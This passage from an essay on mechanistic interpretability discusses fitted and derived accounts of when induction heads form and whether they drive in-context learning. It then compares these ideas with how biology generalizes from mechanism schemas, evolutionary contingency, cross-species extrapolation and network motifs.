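The constants also depend on choices in the analysis. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted only the six combinations in the table, the batch-size exponent for updates changed from −0.37 to −0.47. When they defined emergence by how accurately the model completes a repeated sequence, the exponents became −0.59 for batch size and −0.80 for context length. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, that version predicts about 9,200 updates instead of 2,800. Some delay is reasonable, since the right token has to become more probable than every other candidate before accuracy improves. But even for one model, the time at which induction heads form depends on how emergence is defined, and the exponents are unlikely to be universal.

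### When no induction head forms

The formula applies only if induction heads form at all. In models trained on ordinary web text, they did not form when the context length was 16 tokens or less. More than 95 per cent of passages that short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so there is almost nothing for the heads to copy.

To find out how much repetition is necessary, Aoyama and colleagues used two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B and the second F aren't followed by the same token as before, so reliability is 2/4 = 0.5.

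They generated artificial text with 60 combinations of these values and trained a model on each. The results fell on two sides of a fairly clear boundary, which they fitted as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be above about 0.2 if half of the tokens are repeats, and about 0.89 if only 1 per cent are. With a reliability of 0.1, none formed at any frequency tested.

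This boundary does not carry over to real text. In the same paper's measurements, 64-token passages of web text have a frequency of about 0.17 and a reliability of about 0.07. The boundary would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet induction heads did form in models trained on these passages. This may be because the artificial text spreads repetition evenly over all tokens, while repetition in real text is concentrated in names, set phrases and computer code. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether spreading repetition evenly is a sensible way to simulate language.

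Repetition wasn't always enough to produce induction heads either. When each word in the underlying source was independent of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although some copying showed up on other measures. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only when the words also fell into categories and had the very unequal frequencies typical of language.

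Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which passages in Pythia's training data had contributed most to its induction heads, then retrained models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing these passages, which made up at most 10 per cent of the data in the relevant stretch of training, delayed or suppressed the heads. Repeating them made the heads appear earlier, while removing or repeating the same number of random passages had little effect. Many of the influential passages were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX files.

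So two training runs with the same batch size and context length can form induction heads at different times because their data differ. The formula has no term for the data, and its constant e^13.26 probably reflects the text that Aoyama and colleagues used. But no small set of passages was necessary, since the retrained models eventually reached similar scores, and the scores still rose when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95 per cent of the samples.

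### Deriving the heads in a simpler model

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, tried to derive the circuit instead of fitting a curve to it. In their task, the model sees N pairs, each an item followed by a label, then sees one item again and must give its label. Items and labels are random lists of D numbers, so the model cannot learn the pairs in advance.

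Their transformer has two attention layers with one head each and a final output layer. It stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to a residual stream, so that different kinds of information cannot interfere. The model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D = 64.

Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of D. The argument relies on symmetry:

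1. The items are random and have no preferred direction, so rotating all of them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The same is true of the labels and the codes for positions.
2. If each training step averages over every possible example, the average change to the weights must also be unaffected by such a rotation.
3. The only square matrix that stays the same under every rotation and reflection is a multiple of the identity matrix. A block of D × D weights therefore reduces to a single number, or to two numbers if the block compares positions.
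4. If all the weights start at zero, they have this form at the beginning, and no step can take them out of it.

The first layer then has three free numbers, the second has 12 and the output has four.

In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the repeated item attend to the label that carries a matching record, and one outputs that label. Together they form an induction circuit. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the three grew in almost the same way, but slightly faster. The finding that three are enough rests on these experiments and, unlike the restriction to 19, has not been proved.

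They then assumed that only these three numbers can change, that training steps are infinitely small, and that all the inputs are at right angles to one another. This let them prove the order in which the numbers grow. The output grows first, in a time proportional to N. Before training, attention is spread evenly, so the second layer returns an average of the whole context. The right label is a small part of that average, and using it reduces the error a little.

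The matching step comes next. Each label already contains a little information about its own item, because even untrained attention picks up some of what came before. This signal gets weaker as N grows, so the step takes time proportional to N². The first layer's attention to the previous item comes last and grows quickly, because the rest of the circuit has already formed. With twice as many pairs, the whole circuit takes about four times as long to form.

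This seems to contradict the fitted formula, in which a longer context means fewer updates. The derivation's simplifications explain much of the difference. Every step in the derivation averages over all possible data, so a longer context can't make an update more informative, and batch size can't appear in the result. The task also has only one question per sequence, so extra pairs only add distractors. But in ordinary text, the model makes a prediction at every token, and longer passages contain more repetition.

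Aoyama and colleagues suggest that both effects operate in language models, and that the growing difficulty of finding the right earlier token could explain why the benefit of longer contexts wears off. This is plausible but untested.

The simplifications make it possible to prove the result and explain why the parts form in a particular order. They also leave out most of what one would want to know about a real training run. Copying is the only solution to the task, so the derivation can't be used to predict what kind of text would fail to produce induction heads. The result also gives a rate of growth but not a number of updates.

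### What the heads explain

Predicting when induction heads form would be more useful if they produced most in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether they do, using few-shot tasks, in which the prompt gives some worked examples and the model has to answer a new case. Most people use "in-context learning" to mean learning from examples in this way, which differs from the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

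They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital of this country". To find function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the worked examples so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

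Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested the models on 19 tasks. Removing function-vector heads did much more damage than removing induction heads. The two groups overlap little, but function-vector heads tend to have fairly high induction scores too, so they repeated the test while sparing heads that ranked in the top 2 per cent for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did hardly more harm than removing random ones, while removing function-vector heads still did serious harm.

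Measuring the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens gave the opposite pattern, with induction heads mattering more in models above 345 million parameters. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues therefore came from using a different measure. Model size also mattered. In the smallest model, the two types of head were about equally important for few-shot tasks, so generalizing from small models to larger ones would have been wrong here.

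Induction heads could still be a necessary stage in development. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, while none changed in the other direction. They speculated that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by suppressing copying during training. They left a token out of the loss whenever the model could have predicted it by copying from an earlier matching pair, which excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens. They trained two models with a billion parameters each, one this way and one normally.

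The intervention reduced accuracy at repeating random sequences by 66 per cent compared with the normal model, and the induction heads were fewer and weaker. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.5 per cent with random omission, 93.7 per cent with normal training and 13.3 per cent with copying suppressed.

The model with suppressed copying could still learn in context when it had to produce something new. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", a model should answer "Cairo". On 34 such tasks, the normal model averaged 20.6 per cent and the one with suppressed copying 19.5 per cent. Some of the normal model's successes came from copying, because in several tasks the right answer also appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed those examples, the normal model scored 15.1 per cent and the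 other 22.1 per cent. The model with suppressed copying did worse on most tasks whose answers have to be copied from the prompt.

Both models also became able to do the new-answer tasks at about the same time, and function-vector heads still developed and still mattered. This is good evidence that a sudden burst of induction heads is not a necessary stage. The induction heads didn't disappear completely, though, so weak ones may still help. The main results also come from one random seed per condition, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

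Chen and colleagues' conclusion sounds contrary. When they altered the data to make induction heads appear earlier or later, in-context learning improved or worsened at the same time, which they regard as direct causal evidence for the original hypothesis. But passages full of XML probably teach a model other things too, and better copying would by itself improve some kinds of in-context learning. I find Şahin and colleagues' experiment more convincing on the tasks they tested, because it separates answers that can be copied from those that cannot.

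### A fitted law and a derived one

The emergence formula comes closest of the results so far to passing the test of prediction in language models. It uses only numbers available before training, and it could have failed on the held-out models. It predicts roughly when the first induction heads will appear, but not how many there will be, which layers they will be in, or what the model will use them for.

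Its scope is reasonable and fairly clearly defined. It covers models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, about a 140-fold range, and context lengths from 32 to 2,048 tokens. It goes further than Trott's finding that 1-back heads form at about the same time across Pythia models, because it also predicts how that time should change under other settings. It partly unifies earlier estimates, since much of the spread among them follows from two variables. However, the conditions under which no head forms need a separate formula, which doesn't fit natural text.

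The formula fails the test of derivation because all three of its constants were fitted by least-squares regression. Like Balmer's formula before Bohr, it describes the data without a theory to explain it, and it fits much less closely than Balmer's did. By contrast, Muşat and colleagues' result shows why gradient descent would assemble these particular parts, much as the gradient-flow results do for modular addition, but only for a task and a model that nobody uses in practice.

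The derivation doesn't yet support the empirical formula the way Bohr's derivation supported Balmer's formula, because it leaves out batch size and gets the opposite sign for context length. A better derivation would have to account for finite batches and text that repeats unevenly. It should then give exponents close to −0.37 and −0.62 for the number of updates, and show at what batch size and context length they stop applying.

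## How does biology generalize from mechanisms without universal laws?

A derivation that gave the right exponents for induction heads would be a success in the style of physics. Molecular biologists rarely have such derivations, but they can explain how cells make proteins, and they expect the explanation to hold in species nobody has examined. If their way of generalizing is sound, interpretability researchers may be able to use it without waiting for universal laws.

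In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) add to the minimal definition of a mechanism the requirement that it produce its changes regularly. They call the parts "entities" and what the parts do "activities".

On this account, universal laws have few uses, if any, in molecular biology or neurobiology. Ohm's law describes part of how nerve cells signal, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Biologists rely instead on mechanisms that, at least usually, work the same way under the same conditions. This regularity supports claims about what would have happened otherwise, so it isn't a coincidence, as it would be if every member of a school board happened to be bald. For example, a biologist can work out how a protein would have differed if one base in the DNA had been different.

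### Descriptions with blanks

Biologists usually want to explain a type of mechanism, not a single instance. Machamer and colleagues use the term "mechanism schema" for an abstract description of such a type. Researchers fill in the schema with the particular parts and activities of each case. One way to make a schema is to take a well-understood case and replace its constants with variables.

The modular addition network can illustrate this. We get a schema if we replace its modulus of 113 with p and its five key frequencies with "a few frequencies k". A network that fits the schema turns both numbers into angles at each k, adds the angles, and scores each candidate answer by how well the candidate's angle matches the sum. With p = 113 and k = 40, 44 and 53, the schema describes one of the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from another seed.

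A mechanism sketch, by contrast, has gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill. The first account of the modular addition network was partly a sketch, because it didn't explain how the neurons produced their outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the distinction is too sharp, since completeness is a matter of degree.

Machamer and colleagues also distinguish a schema's abstraction (how much detail it leaves out) from its scope (how many cases it fits). Leaving out detail can't make a description fit fewer cases, but Machamer and colleagues' main example shows that two equally abstract schemas can differ enormously in scope.

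### From DNA to protein

DNA is a chain of four kinds of base, abbreviated A, C, G and T. To make a protein, a cell first transcribes a stretch of DNA into RNA, which has U instead of T. Each base pairs with a partner, so A in the DNA gives U in the RNA, T gives A, C gives G and G gives C. A ribosome then translates the RNA three bases at a time, adding one amino acid to the protein for each triplet, until it reaches a triplet that means stop. The schema is

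DNA → RNA → protein.

Here it is filled in for a DNA sequence much shorter than any real gene:

| Stage | 1st triplet | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | TAC | ACC | TTT | ACT |
| RNA | AUG | UGG | AAA | UGA |
| Protein | methionine | tryptophan | lysine | (stop) |

Biologists can predict the order of amino acids in a protein from the DNA that codes for it. Researchers cannot predict anything nearly as detailed about the circuits of a language model they have not yet examined.

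Biochemists and molecular biologists assembled the schema piece by piece rather than deriving it from laws, and their early versions were wrong or incomplete. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that included the source of energy and the place where proteins form, but no step that put the amino acids in order. In 1954 the molecular biologist James Watson drew one in which RNA had holes of different shapes, and each amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it. He adapted the idea from the physicist George Gamow.

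A comparison across species soon refuted the idea that holes in ribosomal RNA put amino acids in order. DNA sequences differ greatly between species, but the RNA in ribosomes, which contain most of a cell's RNA, turned out to be very similar. RNA with nearly the same holes could hardly put amino acids in such different orders. The explanation was missing messenger RNA, which copies the order from the DNA, and transfer RNA, which delivers the amino acids. Weak bonds between the bases of these two RNAs determine the order.

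In *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, Darden and Craver identify two strategies that researchers used to discover how proteins are made. One is to start with an overall framework and look for something to fill each role, and the other is to reason forwards or backwards from the parts already known. Someone who finds an induction head and asks which earlier head could supply the information it uses is reasoning backwards in the same way.

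The schema has also had to change since. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently reported an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of transcription. Retroviruses such as HIV use this enzyme, so their schema is

RNA → DNA → RNA → protein.

Some other viruses don't use DNA, so their schema is just RNA → protein. Watson's version of the schema had only a one-way arrow from DNA to RNA, so biologists had to add one from RNA to DNA. Francis Crick's version didn't have to change, because he had claimed only that sequence information can't get back out of a protein.

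Another kind of exception affects the table that matches triplets to amino acids, which long seemed universal. In 1979, biologists found that in human mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of a cell's energy, UGA codes for tryptophan instead of stop. In a mitochondrion, the RNA in the example would give a second tryptophan, and the ribosome would continue past it. Several microbes have other variations. These discoveries changed entries in the table but not the order of the stages.

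The retroviral schema is as abstract as DNA → RNA → protein, but it covers far fewer cases. Similarly, the formulas for the Clock and the Pizza leave out about the same amount of detail, and researchers needed experiments to find out which networks each one fits. Describing a circuit's algorithm therefore doesn't establish how many other networks the description applies to.

If every new case required its own variant, the schemas would amount to a catalogue and would fail Kitcher's demand for few and stringent patterns. Biologists can tolerate exceptions to the schema for protein synthesis because the exceptions are rare and biologists mostly know which organisms have them. Machamer and colleagues note that biologists sometimes use the word "theory" for an organized set of schemas whose scope is less than universal. By that standard, interpretability could have a theory without laws, but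 researchers would need to know the scope of its schemas much better than they do now.

### Accidents of evolution

In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995), the philosopher John Beatty argued that we should expect exceptions like these. In his view, some generalizations about living things belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry. The rest are distinctively biological, and they are not laws of nature because they describe outcomes of evolution that could have been different.

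Under Mendel's law of segregation, for example, a parent with two versions of a gene passes each one to about half its offspring, but some genes reach many more than half. The law holds in other cases because a fair way of dividing chromosomes evolved, and further evolution could undo it.

Beatty distinguished weak from strong contingency. A generalization is weakly contingent if a change in conditions would make it false. It is strongly contingent if evolution could have produced something else from the same starting point, even under the same selection pressures.

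Interpretability researchers can tell these apart by retraining a network. The key frequencies in modular addition look strongly contingent, since they change with the random seed. The Clock looks more weakly contingent, since new seeds still produced a Fourier solution, but changing the attention could replace the Clock with the Pizza. Some claims about these networks are not contingent at all, such as the mathematical fact that cos(w(a + b − c)) is highest at the right answer. The comparison is imperfect because a new seed also changes the starting weights, and He and colleagues' equations suggest that these weights largely determine which frequencies the network ends up using.

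The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Beatty, Sandra Mitchell and James Woodward for the view that laws are scarce in sciences like biology. They differ mainly over how much this matters. Mitchell argues that contingency comes in degrees, and that even generalizations in physics may depend on conditions that arose early in the history of the universe. She would ask how stable a generalization is, and under which conditions, before asking whether it is a law. For Woodward, invariance over a limited range is enough, as with Hooke's law. A breeder can use Mendel's rule to predict the results of a cross that nobody has tried, and for this purpose it doesn't matter that evolution could have gone differently.

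I find this reply convincing as a defence of explanation, but it helps less with extrapolation. Someone can know that a generalization applies only within a limited range without knowing whether a new case falls inside it.

### From one species to another

Biologists often have reason to think that a mechanism found in one species also works in related species, because those species share ancestors. The philosopher William Bechtel has examined how research on daily biological rhythms relies on conserved mechanisms, which related species have inherited with little change. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer found mutant fruit flies whose daily cycle was too short, too long or missing, and traced all three faults to one gene. Biologists later worked out that the gene's protein helps to switch off its own gene, which produces a cycle of about a day. They looked for related genes in mammals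 and found them in 1997.

Mice have much the same loop as flies, but its parts differ. In flies, the protein pairs with another called TIM. In mice, that role mainly belongs to a different protein, CRY, whose relative in flies serves chiefly as a light sensor. Common descent was a good reason to look for the same type of mechanism, and even for related genes, but a weaker reason to expect each gene to have kept its function.

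Extrapolating from one species to another can easily become circular. To apply findings from rats to humans, researchers must know that the two are alike in the relevant ways, but if they already knew how the mechanism works in humans, they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. His solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare only the stages of the mechanism where the species are likely to differ.

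One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. In both animals, liver enzymes turn it into a form that damages DNA, and other enzymes can neutralize that form before it does damage. Mice neutralize it much more effectively. To decide which animal is the better guide to humans, researchers can compare these enzymes and the resulting DNA damage in human tissue with those in rats and mice, without knowing every later step towards a tumour. Steel adds that researchers can compare a late stage instead of several earlier ones, because an earlier difference matters only if it affects what comes later.

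Tigges and colleagues took a similar shortcut when they compared only the main steps of a circuit across the Pythia models. The shortcut is riskier in networks, though, because information may bypass the stage that researchers compare. Steel's method also requires knowing in advance where differences are likely. Toxicologists know that species vary in how they break down poisons, but nobody knows as much about which stages of a circuit vary between model families.

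Toxicologists extrapolate to humans partly because testing toxic substances on people would be unethical. Interpretability researchers can usually repeat an ablation on the network they want to understand, so extrapolating from another network mainly saves work. They need to extrapolate only when the network's weights are unavailable or the network does not exist yet.

### The same rhythm from different settings

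Common descent doesn't guarantee that a mechanism has the same settings, even in two animals of the same species. In crabs and lobsters, the neurons of a circuit that controls part of the stomach fire in a fixed three-part sequence. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of this circuit, varying the neurons' properties and the strengths of their connections. Many widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

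These were simulations, so they show what would work, not how much real animals vary. They still make it doubtful that biologists can describe such a circuit by the typical values of its parts. Suppose, for example, that a circuit works when the strengths of two connections multiply to 12. Strengths of 2 and 6 work, and so do 6 and 2, but the averages, 4 and 4, multiply to 16. A useful schema would state how the strengths must relate to each other.

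The same is true of networks trained from different seeds. Averaging the frequencies of two modular addition networks would give a description that fits neither, but the relations in the schema (for example, that input and output waves must have the same frequency and matching phases) hold in both. Circuits that behave similarly on ordinary inputs can still differ under unusual conditions, so their similarity is limited evidence that they will fail in the same way.

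### What networks inherit

The weights of separately trained networks have no common ancestor. If the networks end up with the same circuit, the cause must be something else they share, such as data, objective or architecture. This resembles convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions to a similar problem. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they exit, while in octopuses they run behind it and leave none. Forming an image requires a way to focus light and a way to detect it, but it doesn't require either arrangement of the nerves.

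Convergence therefore supports extrapolation only for properties that the shared problem, or the shared way of solving it, more or less forces on the network. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, cite Cao and Yamins' contravariance principle as a general reason to expect such properties. Harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions, so the principle implies that systems which perform complex tasks efficiently should converge in function. Kästner and Crook add that AI developers increasingly choose similar architectures, which limits the structures that can form.

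These arguments are plausible but don't establish how much convergence to expect. GPT-2 and Pythia models both learned the complex task of predicting text, yet they seem to use different circuits for sentences about two people. The principle may apply better to which inputs models represent as similar, where agreement between models does increase with scale.

Networks that differ only in their random seed are also less independent than separate lineages. They share the same design and training data, so they are more like cloned animals raised in identical conditions. Networks from different developers differ more, although their designs all descend from the original transformer.

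Fine-tuned models have ancestors in a more literal sense. To fine-tune a model, developers copy the weights of a trained network and train it further, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of data. In distillation, they train a new network, often a smaller one, to reproduce an existing network's outputs. Suppose researchers have found that head 6 in layer 9 of some model is a name mover. What they can presume about a second model depends on how the two are related:

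| Second model | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the first | Head 6 in layer 9 is probably still a name mover. |
| Same design and data, new seed | Some head at a similar depth is probably a name mover. |
| Different family | The model may have name movers, but it may do the task another way. |
| Distilled from the first | The model gives similar answers; its circuit could be quite different. |

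Although the numbering of heads is arbitrary, researchers can match heads by number between a model and its fine-tuned version, because each head in the new model began as a copy of the head with the same number. They can also subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly where they differ, which would suggest which stages to compare first. A small difference in weights could still have a large effect, so they would need to confirm the result by ablation.

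Training checkpoints give some evidence about how long such an inheritance lasts, because each checkpoint is an ancestor of the later ones. One Pythia head stopped being a name mover partway through training while the overall algorithm survived, and some induction heads turn into function-vector heads. A head is therefore more likely to have kept its function after brief fine-tuning than after more training. As with the proteins in flies and mice, the type of mechanism may persist even when different parts come to fill its roles.

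Ordinary distillation trains a new network to reproduce the old one's outputs but doesn't copy its internal parts. The XOR networks and the simulated crabs both suggest that many different circuits could produce the same outputs, so the two networks may not share a mechanism. The case for a shared mechanism is stronger if developers start the new network with some of the old one's weights, or also train it to match the old one's activations.

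Descent also affects how strong the evidence is. If ten models fine-tuned from the same base all contain a circuit, that is good reason to expect it in an eleventh. But it's weak evidence that the task tends to produce the circuit, because all ten may have inherited it. Finding the circuit in ten unrelated models would be much stronger evidence. Biologists also have to account for shared descent when they compare species, since a trait that fifty species inherited from one ancestor evolved only once. Anyone surveying released language models would therefore have to record which models derive from which, as well as decide what population they represent.

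### How well does the account fit networks?

Several philosophers have applied this account of mechanisms to AI. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by dividing a behaviour into subfunctions, finding the part of the system that performs each one, and rebuilding the mechanism to check the explanation. The work on curve detectors included all these steps.

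They consider the objection that biology is a discouraging model, since neuroscientists still can't fully explain the brain after decades of work. They reply that AI researchers have much better access to what they study, can carry out any intervention precisely, and may be able to build systems that are easier to study. These are real advantages, but AlgZoo's unexplained networks show that complete access to a very small system isn't always enough to explain it.

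Another objection is that networks may not divide into parts with separate roles. Kästner and Crook answer that this is a matter of degree that only research can settle, and that the parts needn't be neurons or layers. Biologists have a general reason to expect organisms to have fairly separate parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Simon argued that when most interactions happen within parts rather than between them, a system can survive local damage, and evolution can change one part without wrecking the rest. It isn't clear that this argument applies to training, which usually adjusts all the weights together. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars suggests that it may not.

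Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, also finds the account useful but sees two difficulties with it. The stricter versions require an explanation to include every relevant part and activity, down to the physical components. But a neural network is a mathematical specification that many kinds of hardware could run, so Rabiza classes explanations of networks as mechanism sketches, in which researchers deliberately leave out the physical details. In the sketches that Machamer and colleagues describe, the gaps come from ignorance instead. Leaving out the hardware seems harmless when the aim is to compare networks, since two copies of a model on different chips have the same circuits.

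Rabiza's other concern is scale, and I think it is the more serious one. In a complex network, each component's behaviour may depend so heavily on the others that dividing the network into parts works only for small subsystems or toy models. The curve-detector work explained one family of neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of a network with 22 layers. Rabiza suggests that the mechanistic approach may at best yield small, localized explanations, as it often does in neuroscience. When a network can't be divided into parts, he recommends explanations based on the overall pattern of connections.

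Williams and colleagues are more comfortable with partial explanations because they expect mechanisms to be nested inside one another. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither description is more mechanistic than the other. They also recommend studying unusual errors and breakdowns in a network's behaviour, which can indicate which algorithm it uses. The failed carries in five-digit addition are a good example.

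Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some criticisms of mechanistic explanation in neuroscience may carry over to neural networks. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one criticism is that the idea of a mechanism suggests a machine that works step by step, with a separate job for each part, and so misses how the parts of a complex system influence one another over time. Williams and colleagues note that much depends on how broadly philosophers define "mechanism". A definition broad enough to include any causal organization would cover neural networks. But calling a network a mechanism in that sense would give no reason to expect that researchers can divide it into understandable parts or find the same parts in other networks.

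## Can recurring circuit patterns supply a middle level of theory?

Calling every trained network a mechanism rules out almost nothing, while a detailed account of one network covers only that network. In the 1940s the sociologist Robert K. Merton saw a similar gap in his field between attempts at a general theory of society and a mass of unconnected surveys. He recommended middle-range theories, which cover a limited class of phenomena and make claims that research can test.

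One of his examples was relative deprivation. During the Second World War, American soldiers in the Military Police were more satisfied with their chances of promotion than those in the Air Corps, although promotion was much faster in the Air Corps. The explanation was that people compare themselves with those around them, so missing a promotion feels worse when most of one's comrades have been promoted. This explanation applies to many groups besides soldiers, but researchers can't use it to predict anything unless they know whom people compare themselves with.

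The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner later applied the term to biomedicine, where he thought a typical theory was a family of overlapping models. In the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, a repressor protein blocks the genes for digesting lactose when lactose is absent. Other groups of genes need an activator protein instead, so a theory of gene control has to cover several variants and their similarities. Such a family is much like a set of mechanism schemas whose scope biologists roughly know.

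### Counting patterns against chance

Biologists have looked for patterns at this middle level in the wiring of networks. *Network Motifs* (Milo et al., 2002) represents gene regulation in *E. coli* as 424 nodes and 519 arrows. An arrow runs from one gene to another if the first gene's protein controls the second. Arrows can connect three nodes in 13 ways, and the paper counts how often each occurs.

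Some patterns will be common just because a few genes have many arrows. To allow for this, Milo and colleagues compared the real network with 1,000 randomized ones. The usual method is to pick two arrows, U → V and X → Y, replace them with U → Y and X → V, and repeat thousands of times. This preserves each node's number of incoming and outgoing arrows but breaks up larger patterns. Milo and colleagues called a pattern a network motif if fewer than 1 per cent of randomized networks would contain it at least as often as the real one did.

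Only one of the 13 patterns passed in *E. coli*. In this pattern, the feed-forward loop, X controls Y, and both X and Y control Z. It was also a motif in several other networks:

| Network | Feed-forward loops | Average in randomized networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in *E. coli* | 40 | 7 ± 3 |
| Gene regulation in yeast | 70 | 11 ± 4 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 125 | 90 ± 10 |
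| One electronic logic chip | 424 | 2 ± 2 |

In food webs, the same pattern, in which a predator eats both another animal and that animal's prey, was rarer than chance would predict. Milo and colleagues suggested that motifs could define broad classes of network, such as those that process information and those that pass energy up a food chain. Their follow-up, *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks* (2004), grouped networks by how common or rare each small pattern was.

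### How the loop ignores brief signals

The commonest feed-forward loops in *E. coli* and yeast include one in which all three arrows are activating. Suppose that Z switches on only when both X and Y are active:

1. A signal activates X, which starts the production of Y.
2. Y accumulates, but Z stays off until there is enough of it.
3. If the signal ends too soon, X switches off and Z never starts.
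4. If the signal lasts, Z starts after a delay. When the signal ends, Z's production stops at once, because X is no longer active.

The length of the delay depends on how fast Y accumulates. If h is the half-life of Y, then after a time t its level is a fraction 1 − 2^(−t/h) of the maximum. If Z needs a fraction f of that maximum, the delay is

delay = h × log₂[1/(1 − f)].

With a half-life of 30 minutes and a threshold of half Y's maximum, the delay is 30 minutes. A 20-minute signal brings Y to only 37 per cent of its maximum, so Z stays off, while a one-hour signal switches Z on for the last half hour.

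Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested this in living *E. coli*, using a fluorescent protein to track the genes for digesting arabinose, a sugar. The genes responded after a delay of about 20 minutes when the signal appeared but without a delay when it disappeared. The delay was similar in length to the brief false signals the bacterium encounters as its growth conditions change.

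Other motifs seem to have their own uses. According to *Network hypermotifs in biological systems*, genes that repress themselves reach their steady level faster, and that level varies less from cell to cell.

### Is the baseline right?

A motif's significance depends on the randomized networks used for comparison. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, pointed out that neighbouring neurons in the worm are more likely to connect than distant ones, but Milo and colleagues' randomization ignored distance. They built a toy network on a 30 × 30 grid of nodes, in which the chance of a connection depended only on the distance between two nodes. It had the same three motifs as the worm, although none had been selected for its function.

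We therefore can't safely infer from the worm's motifs that evolution selected them. The objection is weaker for gene regulation, where Artzy-Randrup and colleagues considered a baseline based on distance unsuitable. But they also grew networks by attaching each new node preferentially to well-connected ones, without selecting for motifs. Feed-forward loops were more common than expected when the arrows ran from older nodes to newer ones, and rarer than expected when the arrows had random directions.

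A more specific baseline can address some of these doubts. If only distance matters, the directions of the arrows should be random. Three one-way arrows joining three nodes have eight possible combinations of directions. Six are feed-forward loops and two are closed circles. Distance alone therefore predicts about three feed-forward loops for every closed circle, and a much higher ratio would need another explanation.

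The biologists Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde have argued that motifs may be side effects of how genomes grow. If genes X and Y both control gene Z, and a copying error duplicates Z along with the DNA that controls it, X and Y each control both copies. This is a bi-fan, the other motif that Milo and colleagues found in *E. coli*. Duplicating Z in a feed-forward loop produces a second loop. Solé and Valverde's *Evolving complexity* (2020) extends the idea of evolutionary tinkering to software and ecosystems.

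Milo and colleagues had noted that the motifs occur in genes with no common ancestor, which recent duplication can't easily explain. *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology* (Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues, 2019) tested the role of selection more directly by simulating the evolution of gene networks. The model included duplication, deletion and the chance appearance of weak binding sites, so motifs could arise without selection. The networks did best if they responded to a lasting signal and ignored a 10-minute one.

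Feed-forward loops that needed both X and Y evolved often in the most successful networks. They were much rarer without selection, without brief signals, or when responding to a brief signal did no harm. Removing the requirement for both inputs made the networks respond to brief signals and lowered their overall fitness. These simulations show that selection for filtering out brief signals can produce the loop, although they can't establish that it did so in *E. coli*.

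An alternative to the feed-forward loop, called the diamond, also evolved. In the diamond, the signal activates two intermediate genes, one fast and one slow, and the output needs both. When the only disturbance was noise from inside the cell, the diamond evolved but the feed-forward loop did not. Predicting a network's wiring therefore requires knowing where the noise came from as well as what the network had to filter out.

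### The same wiring with opposite effects

Predicting function from wiring is no more reliable. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, modelled the bi-fan with about 30 differential equations, using realistic rates for the production and binding of proteins. They compared five variants and found no behaviour characteristic of the bi-fan. Two of the variants would have identical wiring diagrams, with every arrow activating, but one produced a protein only when both inputs were present, while the other needed only one input.

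The feed-forward loop has the same problem. In the genes that build *E. coli*'s flagella (the filaments it swims with), either X or Y is enough to keep Z active. Z turns on without delay when the signal appears but stays on for about an hour after it ends, the opposite of what happens with arabinose. *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles* adds that a motif's function may also depend on where it is in the network and what it connects to.

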